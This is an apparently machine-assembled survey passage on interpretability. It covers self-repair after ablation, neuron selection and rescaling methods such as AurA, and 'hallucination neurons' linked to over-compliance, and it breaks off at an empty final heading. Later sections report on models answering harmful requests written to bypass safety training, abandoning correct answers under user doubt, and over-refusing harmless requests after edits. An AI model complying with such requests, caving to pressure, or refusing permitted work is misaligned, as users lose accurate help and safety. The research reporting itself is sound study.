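Small errors also accumulate. If each step of a solution is right 99.9% of the time, and errors are independent, a 100-step solution succeeds 90% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, although a test of single steps would show a drop of only 0.9 percentage points.

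### The Hydra effect and backup heads

Later components still receive usable input after a deletion because the stream is additive. Some also change their output in ways that partly make up for the missing component, which researchers call self-repair. To measure it, they distinguish a component's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to a token's logit. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the component and let everything after it respond.

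McGrath and colleagues compared the two in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts:

1. They ran the intact model on a prompt such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and recorded each block's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer.
2. They ablated one attention block by giving it its output from another prompt.
3. They let the later blocks respond and recorded their direct effects again.

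In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 substantially increased the direct effect of the one in layer 20, while the direct effects of other attention blocks hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They also found that some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

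This model compensates for removed components even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for the effect. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout teaches models to compensate. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training may sometimes break components and so reward backups.

Individual heads can have backups too. In GPT-2 small, some heads copy the correct name in the indirect object identification task. When researchers ablate them, later heads that had contributed little copy the name instead. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) proposes that earlier layers add information to the residual stream that prompts heads to copy a name, and that the first heads to respond may also add a signal that the task is done. Ablating those heads removes the signal, so later heads with the same ability respond. When Rushing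 and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the original heads normally receive, the backup heads did start copying names.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) followed this process in Pythia-410M by removing ten heads that retrieve information, one after another. Backup heads contributed more, while the contribution of heads that suppress copied tokens shrank towards zero. Cutting only the direct connection between the removed heads and the backups didn't reproduce the backups' response, so they must also respond to changes that reach them through other components.

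Self-repair also occurs on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several model families and found it in many of the later layers. It was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, but sometimes it more than made up for the removed head, so the ablation improved the prediction. Some kinds of heads, including those that attend to the previous token, did not seem to have backups.

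### Repair by removing opposition

A component can appear to compensate for an ablated one without taking over its function. Suppose component P adds 1 to a logit, and a later component N responds to P by subtracting 0.7. Ablating P removes both effects, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda would count the 0.7 difference as self-repair, although N has only stopped subtracting.

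They traced much of this effect to small groups of neurons. When they ablated one head in Llama-7B, the single most helpful neuron in the final MLP block made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons differed between prompts, so a researcher could not prevent the repair by disabling a fixed set.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such opposition explains self-repair in general. They studied how four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal for the verdict. They varied this signal by a dose λ, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neurons their values for the opposite answer. They describe a later component's contribution to the verdict as

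E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the component's contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the signal. If own = 1 and γ = −2, the contribution is −1 normally, 1 when the signal is removed and 3 when it is reversed. A standard ablation would show only the change from −1 to 1, which looks like a backup switching on, even though γ stays the same in the formula and only the signal changes.

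Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted to the three main doses also predicted results at the half doses, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. A component that switched on only after some threshold would have produced a bent curve. This is good evidence for steady opposition in this task, but Ahmad and colleagues chose components linked to words for truth and falsity, and they acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well as a line. In GPT-2 small's circuit for the name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the formula, and all seven opposed the signal.

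### How normalisation restores a logit

Some self-repair comes from the normalisation of the final residual stream and requires no response from any head or neuron. The normalisation divides the stream by a number proportional to its norm, so if removing a head shrinks the norm from 10 to 9, every remaining contribution is multiplied by 10/9, an increase of about 11%.

Rushing and Nanda give the resulting change in the correct token's logit, when no other component responds, as

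Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 8 and the head supplies 1 of it. With S/S′ = 10/9, the logit changes by 0.89 − 1.11 = −0.22. It ends at 7.78, not 7, so normalisation seems to have repaired 78% of the loss.

However, normalisation also increases the logits of wrong answers. If a rival token has a logit of 5 that doesn't depend on the head, it rises to 5.56. The gap between the right answer and the rival, which determines their relative probabilities, was 3 before the ablation. It would have fallen to 2 if the divisor had stayed the same, but falls to 2.22 with the new divisor, so normalisation restores only 22% of the lost gap.

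Removing a head usually shrinks the norm of the residual stream, because the head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation divisor fell on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zeroing. Across many layers and models, they estimate that normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as a rough guide.

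Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation. This figure isn't directly comparable with Rushing and Nanda's, because Rushing and Nanda measured the logit of one token, while Ahmad and colleagues measured the gap between true and false answers. As the example shows, the same change in the divisor can look much more important when measured by a single token's logit.

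### What a small effect of ablation can show

Because of self-repair, a component can be active and important even if ablating it changes little. Suppose head A directly adds 1.0 to a logit and head B adds 0.3. If later components restore 80% of A's effect after ablation and none of B's, ablating A lowers the logit by 0.2 and ablating B lowers it by 0.3. B then appears more important, although A contributes more than three times as much in the intact model.

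Rushing and Nanda think that searches for circuits can often tolerate this error. A few components are usually so much more important than the rest that they stand out even after partial repair, but borderline components may be wrongly included or excluded. Researchers can detect the repair by comparing direct and total effects. They can also hold the normalisation divisor at its original value, or change only what selected later components receive.

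Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, ablated four, six or all eight heads of one layer at once in a small attention-only model that continues number sequences. Accuracy stayed close to normal when averaged over the choice of layer. The task therefore didn't depend on any one head in a typical layer, although the average could hide a single essential layer. The result also doesn't show that the heads were unused, since other layers might have done the same work.

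Self-repair means that other parts of the model can restore a behaviour that an ablation was meant to remove. If two heads can each produce the behaviour and one is normally inactive, ablating only the active one may have little effect. An ablation that works on some prompts may also fail on others that activate different backup heads. A convincing test would therefore ablate the likely backups too and use prompts that were not used to choose the heads.

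## How are neurons chosen and rescaled to change one behaviour?

Most methods for changing one behaviour through individual neurons follow the same steps:

1. Collect texts that show the behaviour and comparable texts that don't.
2. Run the model on both sets and score each neuron by how closely its activation tracks the behaviour.
3. Select the neurons with the highest scores.
4. Zero, dampen or amplify those neurons while the model runs.

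Wang, Yang and Peng (2025), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, paired each question with a right and a wrong answer. For each unit, they averaged the difference in activation between the right and wrong answers. They then selected the K units with the largest average differences and multiplied their activations by 1 + δ. They chose K and δ by testing a range of values.

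On six multiple-choice tasks, amplifying units in the outputs of attention heads raised the average accuracy of Llama2-7B-chat from 68.2% to 73.7%. Fine-tuning the model on each task raised the average to 90.6%. The best kind of unit depended on the task. Amplifying MLP neurons reduced a toxicity score from 49.7 to 17.1, while amplifying head outputs reduced it only to 34.5. Amplification multiplies a unit's activation, so it can only strengthen a signal that the unit already carries on the current input.

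### Ways of scoring a neuron

The simplest score is the activation difference, which is the neuron's average activation on texts with the behaviour minus its average on texts without it. A second score measures how well the neuron's activation alone separates the two sets of texts. A third method trains one classifier on many neurons together and scores each neuron by the weight the classifier assigns it. Gao and colleagues chose their hallucination-related neurons this way. A neuron's weight then depends on which other neurons are included, because the classifier may give little or no weight to one that duplicates another.

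None of these scores measures whether the neuron affects the output. Gradient attribution estimates this by multiplying a change in the activation by the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the activation changes. Suppose neuron 1 averages 5 with the behaviour and 2 without it, and raising it by 1 adds 0.1 to the relevant logit. Neuron 2 averages 1.2 with the behaviour and 1.0 without it, and raising it by 1 adds 4 to the same logit. Neuron 1 then scores 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and neuron 2 scores 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so neuron 2 ranks higher even though its activation changes less.

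| Score | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| activation difference | 3 | 0.2 |
| difference × gradient | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The two scores rank the neurons in opposite orders. Either neuron might make the better single-neuron classifier, depending on how much each one's activation varies from text to text.

A gradient is exact only for very small changes, so researchers often use more robust versions. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual value. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output, dividing each unit's share of the result among its inputs.

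### Testing whether the scores find the right neurons

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared seven selection methods by zeroing rows of weight matrices, and their biases, in attention and MLP blocks. This permanently zeroes the activation that each row produces. They first tested whether each method could identify rows that matter little for predicting text. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B:

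| Selection method | Correlation between rankings from 8 and 128 texts | Perplexity after zeroing the lowest-ranked 30% of rows |
|---|---|---|
| average activation size | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| weight size × activation size | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |
| integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| LRP and integrated gradients combined | 0.945 | 66 |

The two methods with the most stable rankings were by far the worst at finding rows the model could do without. So if a method picks the same neurons from a new sample of text, that is poor evidence that they are the right ones. Even with the best method, removing 30% of the rows left the model with a high perplexity.

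In the second test, Eswar and colleagues tried to make models refuse harmful requests by zeroing rows that promote compliance. They scored each row by how much it favoured compliant openings such as "Sure" over refusals such as "Unfortunately". They then subtracted the row's score on harmless requests from its score on matched harmful ones, and penalised rows that mattered for predicting ordinary text.

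In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attribution methods raised the refusal rate for requests about hate and crime to 82–95%. The model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests, and perplexity rose by 2 to 4. Selecting rows by average activation size instead lowered the refusal rate for hateful requests from 49% to 12%.

Eswar and colleagues zeroed the same number of randomly chosen rows in each layer, using three random sets per topic, to check whether attribution had found the right rows or only the right layers.

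| Topic of harmful request | Refusal with rows chosen by LRP | Average refusal with random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| hate | 81% | 27% |
| crime | 93% | 26% |
| adult content | 50% | 4% |
| medical | 77% | 0.3% |
| legal | 56% | 0.5% |

This is strong evidence that the choice of rows matters, but it doesn't show that these rows are the model's only mechanism for refusal. LRP and integrated gradients each selected a top 1% of rows, and the two sets shared only 3–6% of their combined rows, yet both increased refusal. Integrated gradients did better in nine of ten comparisons on two small Llama models, while each method did better in half of the comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

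The effect was also less specific than the results on matched requests suggest. On a harder set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The edits for hate and crime lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 22 to 34 percentage points. For medical and legal requests, the method had to zero so many rows that general abilities collapsed.

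The classifier that detected refusals is sensitive to typical refusal wording, which the selection method also targeted, so a model that had only learned to open its answers like a refusal could have scored well. Eswar and colleagues consider this unlikely because the effect also appeared on a different set of harmful requests. Their comparison also leaves out activation differences and single-neuron classifiers, so its results for average activation size provide little evidence about those methods.

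### AurA: dampening neurons that respond to toxic text

AurA, the method Suau and colleagues developed to reduce toxic output, uses single neurons as classifiers. They ran models on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions and recorded each neuron's highest value in each comment. They counted every output of the matrices in an MLP block as a neuron, including the entries of the vector that the block adds to the residual stream.

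They score a neuron by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gives a higher value than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A neuron that separates the two perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and one that carries no information about toxicity has an AUROC of 0.5. The scaling factor for a neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 is

α = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5) = 2(1 − AUROC)

Suppose a neuron's highest values are 5 and 3 on two toxic comments, and 4 and 1 on two non-toxic ones. The toxic value is higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75 and α is 0.5. AurA therefore halves the neuron's value on every token of every text. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.9 keeps 20% of its value, and one with an AUROC of 0.52 keeps 96%. AurA leaves neurons with an AUROC of 0.5 or lower unchanged. In practice, the strongest dampening left neurons with roughly 20–30% of their value.

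To measure toxicity, Suau and colleagues had each model continue a prompt 25 times and estimated the probability that at least one continuation was toxic.

| Model | Toxicity, original → AurA | Perplexity on Wikipedia, original → AurA | Perplexity on toxic comments, original → AurA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.382 → 0.289 | 29.1 → 28.1 | 196 → 260 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 → 0.180 | 9.0 → 9.5 | 171 → 312 |
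| Falcon-40B | 0.395 → 0.243 | 7.4 → 7.6 | 152 → 294 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 → 0.187 | 6.0 → 6.3 | 197 → 398 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 → 0.240 | 5.7 → 6.0 | 185 → 330 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 → 0.218 | 6.0 → 8.0 | 57 → 3,853 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 → 0.173 | 6.2 → 7.0 | 168 → 299 |

In every model, perplexity rose much more on toxic text than on neutral text, as it should if the dampening is selective. In Falcon-7B it rose by 0.5 on Wikipedia and by 141 on toxic comments. Llama 2 is an outlier, where it rose by 2.0 on Wikipedia and 68-fold on toxic comments. Dampening random sets of neurons in MPT-7B raised perplexity but barely changed toxicity, so general damage doesn't explain the reduction in toxicity.

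Human ratings confirm that AurA reduces toxicity, but they show a larger loss of quality than perplexity on neutral text does. Annotators compared continuations of 100 prompts per model with and without AurA. On average, they judged the AurA version less toxic in 35% of cases and more toxic in 14%, and less coherent with the prompt in 32% and more coherent in 14%. For Llama 2, they judged the AurA version less coherent in half of cases and more coherent in 7%.

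AurA also lowered Falcon-7B's score on a trivia test by 15.5 percentage points, partly because the model gave longer answers that the test's exact matching marked as wrong. When Suau and colleagues also accepted answers that contained the original model's answer, the drop was about 9 points.

How well AurA works depends on the examples used to select neurons. Suau and colleagues gave Falcon-7B-instruct 12 instructions that encouraged toxic text, and AurA reduced toxicity under all of them. Under ten, toxicity fell below the model's normal level of 0.385. But when the instruction was to write like a combative, unethical and foolish person, toxicity fell only from 0.767 to 0.697. They suggest that the toxic comments used to select neurons may not capture concepts such as "unethical" and "foolish".

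### Why graded dampening worked better than zeroing

Suau and colleagues compared three ways of changing the same kind of neurons in MPT-7B:

| Method | Neurons changed | Reduction in toxicity | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| zeroing | all with AUROC above 0.5 | not reported | above 1,000 |
| zeroing | best number | 1.1 times | +0.06 |
| one factor for all | all with AUROC above 0.5 | not reported | above 1,000 |
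| one factor for all | best number | 2.3 times | +0.92 |
| AurA | all with AUROC above 0.5 | 1.8 times | +0.34 |

Many neurons score above 0.5, but many of them probably have little to do with toxicity, since an irrelevant neuron has about an even chance of scoring slightly above 0.5. Zeroing these neurons also removes their other functions. AurA barely changes those that score only slightly above 0.5, so it can include many neurons without making the model collapse.

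Dampening a neuron that is useful for both toxic and ordinary text preserves part of its signal. Suau and colleagues could dampen about 4,000 neurons in MPT-7B while preserving perplexity when they multiplied each activation by 0.5. Zeroing more than 2,000 raised both perplexity and toxicity. This fits the earlier finding by Qin and colleagues that some neurons can lose half their activation with little harm but disable a model when zeroed. A larger set of neurons is more likely to include some of these.

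AurA's main advantage over a well-tuned uniform factor is that researchers don't have to search for the right factor and number of neurons in each model. The uniform factor reduced toxicity further but also raised perplexity more.

Dampening with AurA reduced toxicity less than zeroing did in both Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, and in Mistral-7B it also raised perplexity more. Both models have gated MLPs, but Suau and colleagues left open what role this architectural difference plays. One possible factor is that AurA scales the two terms of a gated neuron's product separately, so the dampening compounds. If it halves both terms, the neuron keeps at most a quarter of a positive activation.

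### What followed AurA

*SGM* (2025) applies AurA's formula to models that process images as well as text. It rescales only neurons whose AUROC exceeds a chosen threshold, so the many neurons weakly related to the behaviour stay unchanged.

AurA's scaling factor depends on how well a neuron separates toxic from non-toxic text, not on how far the neuron's value needs to move. Suppose a neuron has values of 4, 6 and 8 on toxic sentences and 1, 2 and 3 on non-toxic ones. The separation is perfect, so AurA sets the neuron to zero, a value it has on neither kind of text. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of AurA's developers, instead fits a line that maps the toxic values onto the non-toxic ones. In this example the line is a′ = 0.5a − 1, which turns 4, 6 and 8 into 1, 2 and 3. Because this method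 adds a constant as well as scaling, it is partly a form of steering.

| Model and method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, original | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1% |
| Gemma2-2B, AurA | 2.12% | 14.18 | 53.0% |
| Gemma2-2B, fitted line | 0.56% | 14.79 | 51.3% |
| Llama3-8B, original | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| Llama3-8B, AurA | 1.90% | 9.52 | 65.5% |
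| Llama3-8B, fitted line | 1.35% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

The fitted line reduced toxicity more than AurA did but also lowered MMLU accuracy slightly more. It raised scores on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness by 5 points in Gemma and 8 in Llama, while AurA changed them by less than 0.2. Dampening seems better suited to suppressing a behaviour than to producing one.

Other researchers doubt that toxicity-related neurons are the right target. Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Experts*, argue that methods based on individual neurons are unstable, depend on context and often harm language ability. They examine layer-wise representations instead. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) compares editing neurons with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Replacing the activations of the most toxic neurons reduced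 toxicity less than DPO did. Matching DPO required changing four groups of neurons, so the most toxic neurons account for only part of what training changes.

### Learning the scaling factors

A researcher can also find each factor by optimisation instead of deriving it from a score. An early example is *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021), which learns a mask that selects a small share of neurons, such as 1–5%, and replaces their activations.

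Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, learn a number s for each of many places in a model, such as an MLP block's output at one token. They multiply the whole activation vector there by

α = 1 + βs

where β sets the direction and strength of the intervention for all places at once. With β = 0 the model is unchanged. They train the values of s with three aims:

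- Effectiveness: the model should prefer the correct answer when β = 1 and a chosen wrong answer when β = −1.
- Faithfulness: the probabilities of other tokens should stay the same. The training therefore penalises the KL divergence from the original output. This differs from the faithfulness of a circuit.
- Minimality: as few values of s as possible should differ from zero. The training penalises the sum of their absolute values.

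Their opening example is the prompt "Rome is in", with "Italy" as the correct answer and "France" as the wrong one. Suppose one MLP block adds 2 to the logit of "Italy" relative to "France", and the rest of the model subtracts 1. If only that block is scaled, and later layers don't respond, the gap between the two logits is

2(1 + βs) − 1

The gap is normally 1, so the model answers "Italy". With s = 0.75, the gap rises to 2.5 at β = 1 and falls to −0.5 at β = −1, where the answer switches to "France". With s = 0.4, the gap at β = −1 is still 0.2, so the intervention fails. Any s above 0.5 works, and the penalties for faithfulness and minimality favour a value just above 0.5.

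The aims conflict to some extent because the KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, including the two answers, so even a perfectly targeted switch counts as some loss of faithfulness. Stoehr and colleagues therefore varied the weights of the penalties and compared the best trade-offs. They used two artificial tasks, choosing between names and answering questions such as "What is the capital of Germany?" after a false statement that it is Paris.

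Scaling was about as effective and faithful as steering vectors trained in the same way, with far fewer parameters. For a 19-token prompt in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, using one factor per token and layer requires 912 parameters. Using a 1,600-entry steering vector per token and layer requires 1,459,200. The learned factors are also easy to interpret. They tended to strengthen activations at the correct answer's token in the prompt and weaken those at the wrong answer's token.

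Scaling was less effective than steering vectors in one direct comparison on the capitals task. The average shortfall in effectiveness, where zero is perfect, was 1.57 on new prompts for scaling and 0.12 for steering vectors. When the wording also changed, the shortfalls were 2.66 and 2.16, so neither method worked well. Part of the problem is that each scaling factor applies to a fixed position in the prompt. Stoehr and colleagues also tested factors calculated from the activation itself, which can follow a relevant token to a new position. These had shortfalls of 0.30 on new prompts and 2.10 with new wording.

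The largest model in these experiments had 1.5 billion parameters. The experiments measured faithfulness only on next-token prediction on the task's own prompts, so a high score doesn't show that unrelated abilities remain intact.

### Language-specific neurons

Some neurons are active mainly on text in one language. A common way to find them is language activation probability entropy (LAPE). For each neuron, researchers measure how often its activation is above zero in each language, divide by the total over all languages to get shares Pₗ, and calculate the entropy, −Σ Pₗ ln Pₗ. Low entropy means the activity is concentrated in a few languages. A neuron active on 60% of Hindi text and 2% of text in each of three other languages has an entropy of 0.40, compared with 1.39 for a neuron equally active in all four.

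Earlier studies found that deactivating language-specific neurons makes a model worse at generating text in the corresponding language. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, asked whether activating them could help. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on tasks in English, then tested the models in other languages while setting the activations of the target language's neurons to fixed values, such as their average or 90th percentile on Wikipedia text in that language.

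On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, replacing the activations of Llama's LAPE neurons with their averages changed accuracy from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi, from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu and from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese. The effects on question answering were larger and mostly harmful. The table gives Llama's percentage of exactly correct answers. The second selection method ranks neurons by how often they exceed a high percentile of their activations.

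| Language and selection method | Unchanged | Average | 90th percentile | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese, LAPE | 41 | 40 | 31 | 32 |
| Hindi, LAPE | 38 | 40 | 36 | 23 |
| Chinese, LAPE | 56 | 10 | 3 | 33 |
| Vietnamese, percentile | 41 | 39 | 23 | 42 |
| Hindi, percentile | 38 | 34 | 36 | 38 |
| Chinese, percentile | 56 | 61 | 56 | 55 |

Mondal and colleagues conclude that these neurons also carry information needed for the task, which overwriting destroys. Fine-tuning only the language-specific neurons didn't help either, with results similar to fine-tuning random ones. Multiplying the activations by a factor above 1 would keep this information, but they didn't test whether that would improve transfer.

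They also argue that setting a neuron to zero may not turn it off, because zeroing raised perplexity without a similar drop in task performance, whereas lower values did more harm. Their results only partly support this. Zeroing the LAPE neurons cut Llama's exact answers in Hindi from 38% to 23%, while setting them to their 10th percentile left the figure at 37%. The idea is plausible, since activations in these models can be negative, so zero may be unusually high for some neurons.

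Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) consider individual neurons unreliable targets because one neuron can encode language, topic and style together. Their method, Neural FOXP2, selects sparse autoencoder features instead and shifts them towards Hindi or Spanish. They report better results in both languages on translation, question answering and other tasks in Llama-3 8B. The method steers features rather than rescaling neurons, so the improvement can't be credited to the choice of features alone.

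### Nonlinear effects and interactions between neurons

Scores for single neurons can also fail because a neuron's effect may not be proportional to the change in its activation. Suppose a later ReLU neuron outputs n − 3 when an earlier neuron's activation n exceeds 3, and 0 otherwise. If n starts at 2, raising it by 1 has no effect, raising it by 2 produces an output of 1, and raising it by 4 produces 3. The gradient at n = 2 is zero, so gradient attribution would rate the earlier neuron as irrelevant.

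In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in Llama 3.2 3B, using "neuron" to mean a single number in an attention head's output. They added a value to selected neurons, which is a sparse form of steering. For English-to-French word translation, they examined the 16 neurons with the largest predicted benefit. Changing some of these lowered the correct answer's logit, and the logit did not rise in proportion to the size of the change. When they changed two neurons together, the best result came from using a different strength for each.

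The method therefore starts with a gradient estimate, then repeatedly revises which neurons to change and by how much, re-estimating the effects each time with the current changes in place. The tests covered 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and used prompts that gave no examples or instructions. The table shows average accuracy on the six tasks whose answers were not in the prompt. Function vectors are a standard steering method.

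| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| no intervention | 2% | 4% |
| function vector at its best layer | 57% | 33% |
| 64 neurons, gradient estimate and one shared strength | 66% | 53% |
| 64 neurons, repeatedly revised | 89% | 87% |

The gap between the last two rows is the loss from treating neurons as independent and scaling their changes by one shared factor. Ernst and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer, so the results don't show how well the models would write longer text under the same changes.

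A separate experiment tested longer text by making Gemma-2 models include particular concepts in their responses. The analysis of the 9-billion-parameter model covered 150 successfully induced concepts, with 256 neurons for each. Related concepts tended to share neurons. However, 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the sets, even though the concepts ranged from grammatical patterns to subject matter. Those neurons probably support text generation more broadly, so selecting neurons by their effect on one behaviour doesn't ensure that they affect only that behaviour.

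## Do the reported hallucination neurons control hallucination?

A language model hallucinates when it states something plausible but false. Gao and colleagues reported in December 2025 that fewer than 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons predict when it will do so, and that scaling these neurons changes how readily it goes along with misleading or harmful requests. Their work raises three separate claims:

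- The neurons predict false answers.
- Changing the neurons changes the model's behaviour.
- The behaviour comes from these neurons and no others.

There is strong evidence that the reported neurons predict hallucination, at least on questions similar to those used to select them. Scaling them seems to change compliance, but there is little evidence that it makes answers more accurate. The evidence also suggests that these neurons are not unique.

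### Finding the neurons

Gao and colleagues started with TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. They applied the same procedure to each model:

1. Sample ten answers to each question. Keep 1,000 questions that the model always answers correctly and 1,000 that it always answers wrongly without admitting ignorance.
2. Use another model, GPT-4o, to mark the tokens that state the answer, such as a name.
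3. Calculate each neuron's contribution to its MLP block's output, averaged separately over the answer tokens and all other tokens.
4. Train a linear classifier to distinguish the answer tokens of false answers from everything else, including the answer tokens of correct answers.

The classifier gives each neuron j a weight θⱼ, and training minimises the prediction error plus an L1 penalty, λ Σ|θⱼ|, which sets most weights to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. These contribute more when the answer is false.

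A larger λ leaves fewer neurons. Gao and colleagues chose the value that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's TriviaQA score with the selected neurons suppressed. Including the TriviaQA score helps exclude neurons the model needs for ordinary answers, but it also means that good TriviaQA performance after suppression is partly a result of the selection.

### Predicting false answers

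The table shows how often the classifiers correctly identified answers as true or false. The figures in brackets are for classifiers trained on the same number of random neurons.

| Model | H-neurons as a share of all neurons | General knowledge | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.035% | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001% | 81.0% (61.1%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
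| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010% | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018% | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001% | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

Classifiers using H-neurons detected hallucinations better than classifiers using random neurons in every case except Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things. The H-neuron classifiers also worked on the models before instruction tuning, so the signal probably arises in pre-training.

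Other researchers have reproduced the result. *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons* (Nguyen) found 38 such neurons in Gemma 3 4B and used them to identify false answers to new questions with 76.5% accuracy. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model and obtained an AUROC of 0.811 on general knowledge questions and 0.974 on biomedical questions, but only 0.628 on questions people had typed into a search engine.

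The signal is weaker across very different tasks. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on six domains in five models. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain but only 0.563 when they applied a classifier to another domain, which is not far above chance. They counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, including a misjudged moral question or a missed flaw in code, so some of the failure to transfer may reflect different kinds of error rather than different kinds of hallucination.

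### Changing compliance

Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors α from 0 to 3 and measured four kinds of compliance:

- accepting a false premise, such as a question about cats' feathers
- following a passage that contains false information
- abandoning a correct answer after the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- answering harmful requests written to get around safety training

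All four generally increased with α. For each increase of 1 in α, compliance rose by an average of about 3.0 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. But the curves were uneven. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, amplification first made the model more likely to give in to the user's doubts, then less likely. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification pushes activations out of distribution.

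They interpret the results as evidence that H-neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. Hallucination would then be one example, in which the model gives an answer because the user expects one. But they report no random-neuron control for the scaling experiments, so these results alone can't rule out a general effect of disturbing the model.

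Nguyen added this control for Gemma 3 4B, asking the model 1,000 questions, each with a misleading passage, and instructing it to rely on its own knowledge if the passage conflicted with that knowledge. The figures below are the percentages of answers that followed the passage. They come from the progress report *Week 2* and the later *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger*.

| Neurons scaled | α = 0 | α = 1 (unchanged) | α = 3 |
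|---|---|---|---|
| 38 H-neurons | 64.2% | 66.0% | 70.5% |
| 38 random neurons, average of eight sets | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.1% |

This is good evidence that the effect depends on which neurons are scaled, but the effect is small. The model followed the passage at every α on 600 questions and at no α on 262, so scaling made a difference on only 138. Acceptance of false premises rose by 4.8 points between α = 0 and α = 3, and scaling random sets of neurons again had almost no effect.

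The result for harmful requests is less certain. When Nguyen cut responses off at 256 tokens, as Gao and colleagues had, the share of harmful responses rose by 6.2 percentage points between α = 0 and α = 3. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, it rose only from 30.4% to 33.4% (95% confidence interval for the change −1.2 to 7.2 points). At low α the model tended to write a long disclaimer before the harmful content, so the shorter limit often cut off the evidence that the model had complied.

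Amplification may still have made the harmful responses worse. Under one grading system, the share in the most actionable category rose from 3.8% to 14.0%. But whether the total number of harmful responses clearly increased also depended on the grader. Nguyen used one small model and a different set of requests, so the size of any error in Gao and colleagues' figures is uncertain.

Scoring errors might also explain some of the uneven curves. In another version of Nguyen's misleading-passage test, the prompt asked for the text of an answer, but the scoring program looked for its letter. At α = 3 the program failed to parse 150 of the 1,000 answers, and compliance appeared to fall to 63.6%. Matching answers by their text raised measured compliance to 72.1%.

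### Changing factual accuracy

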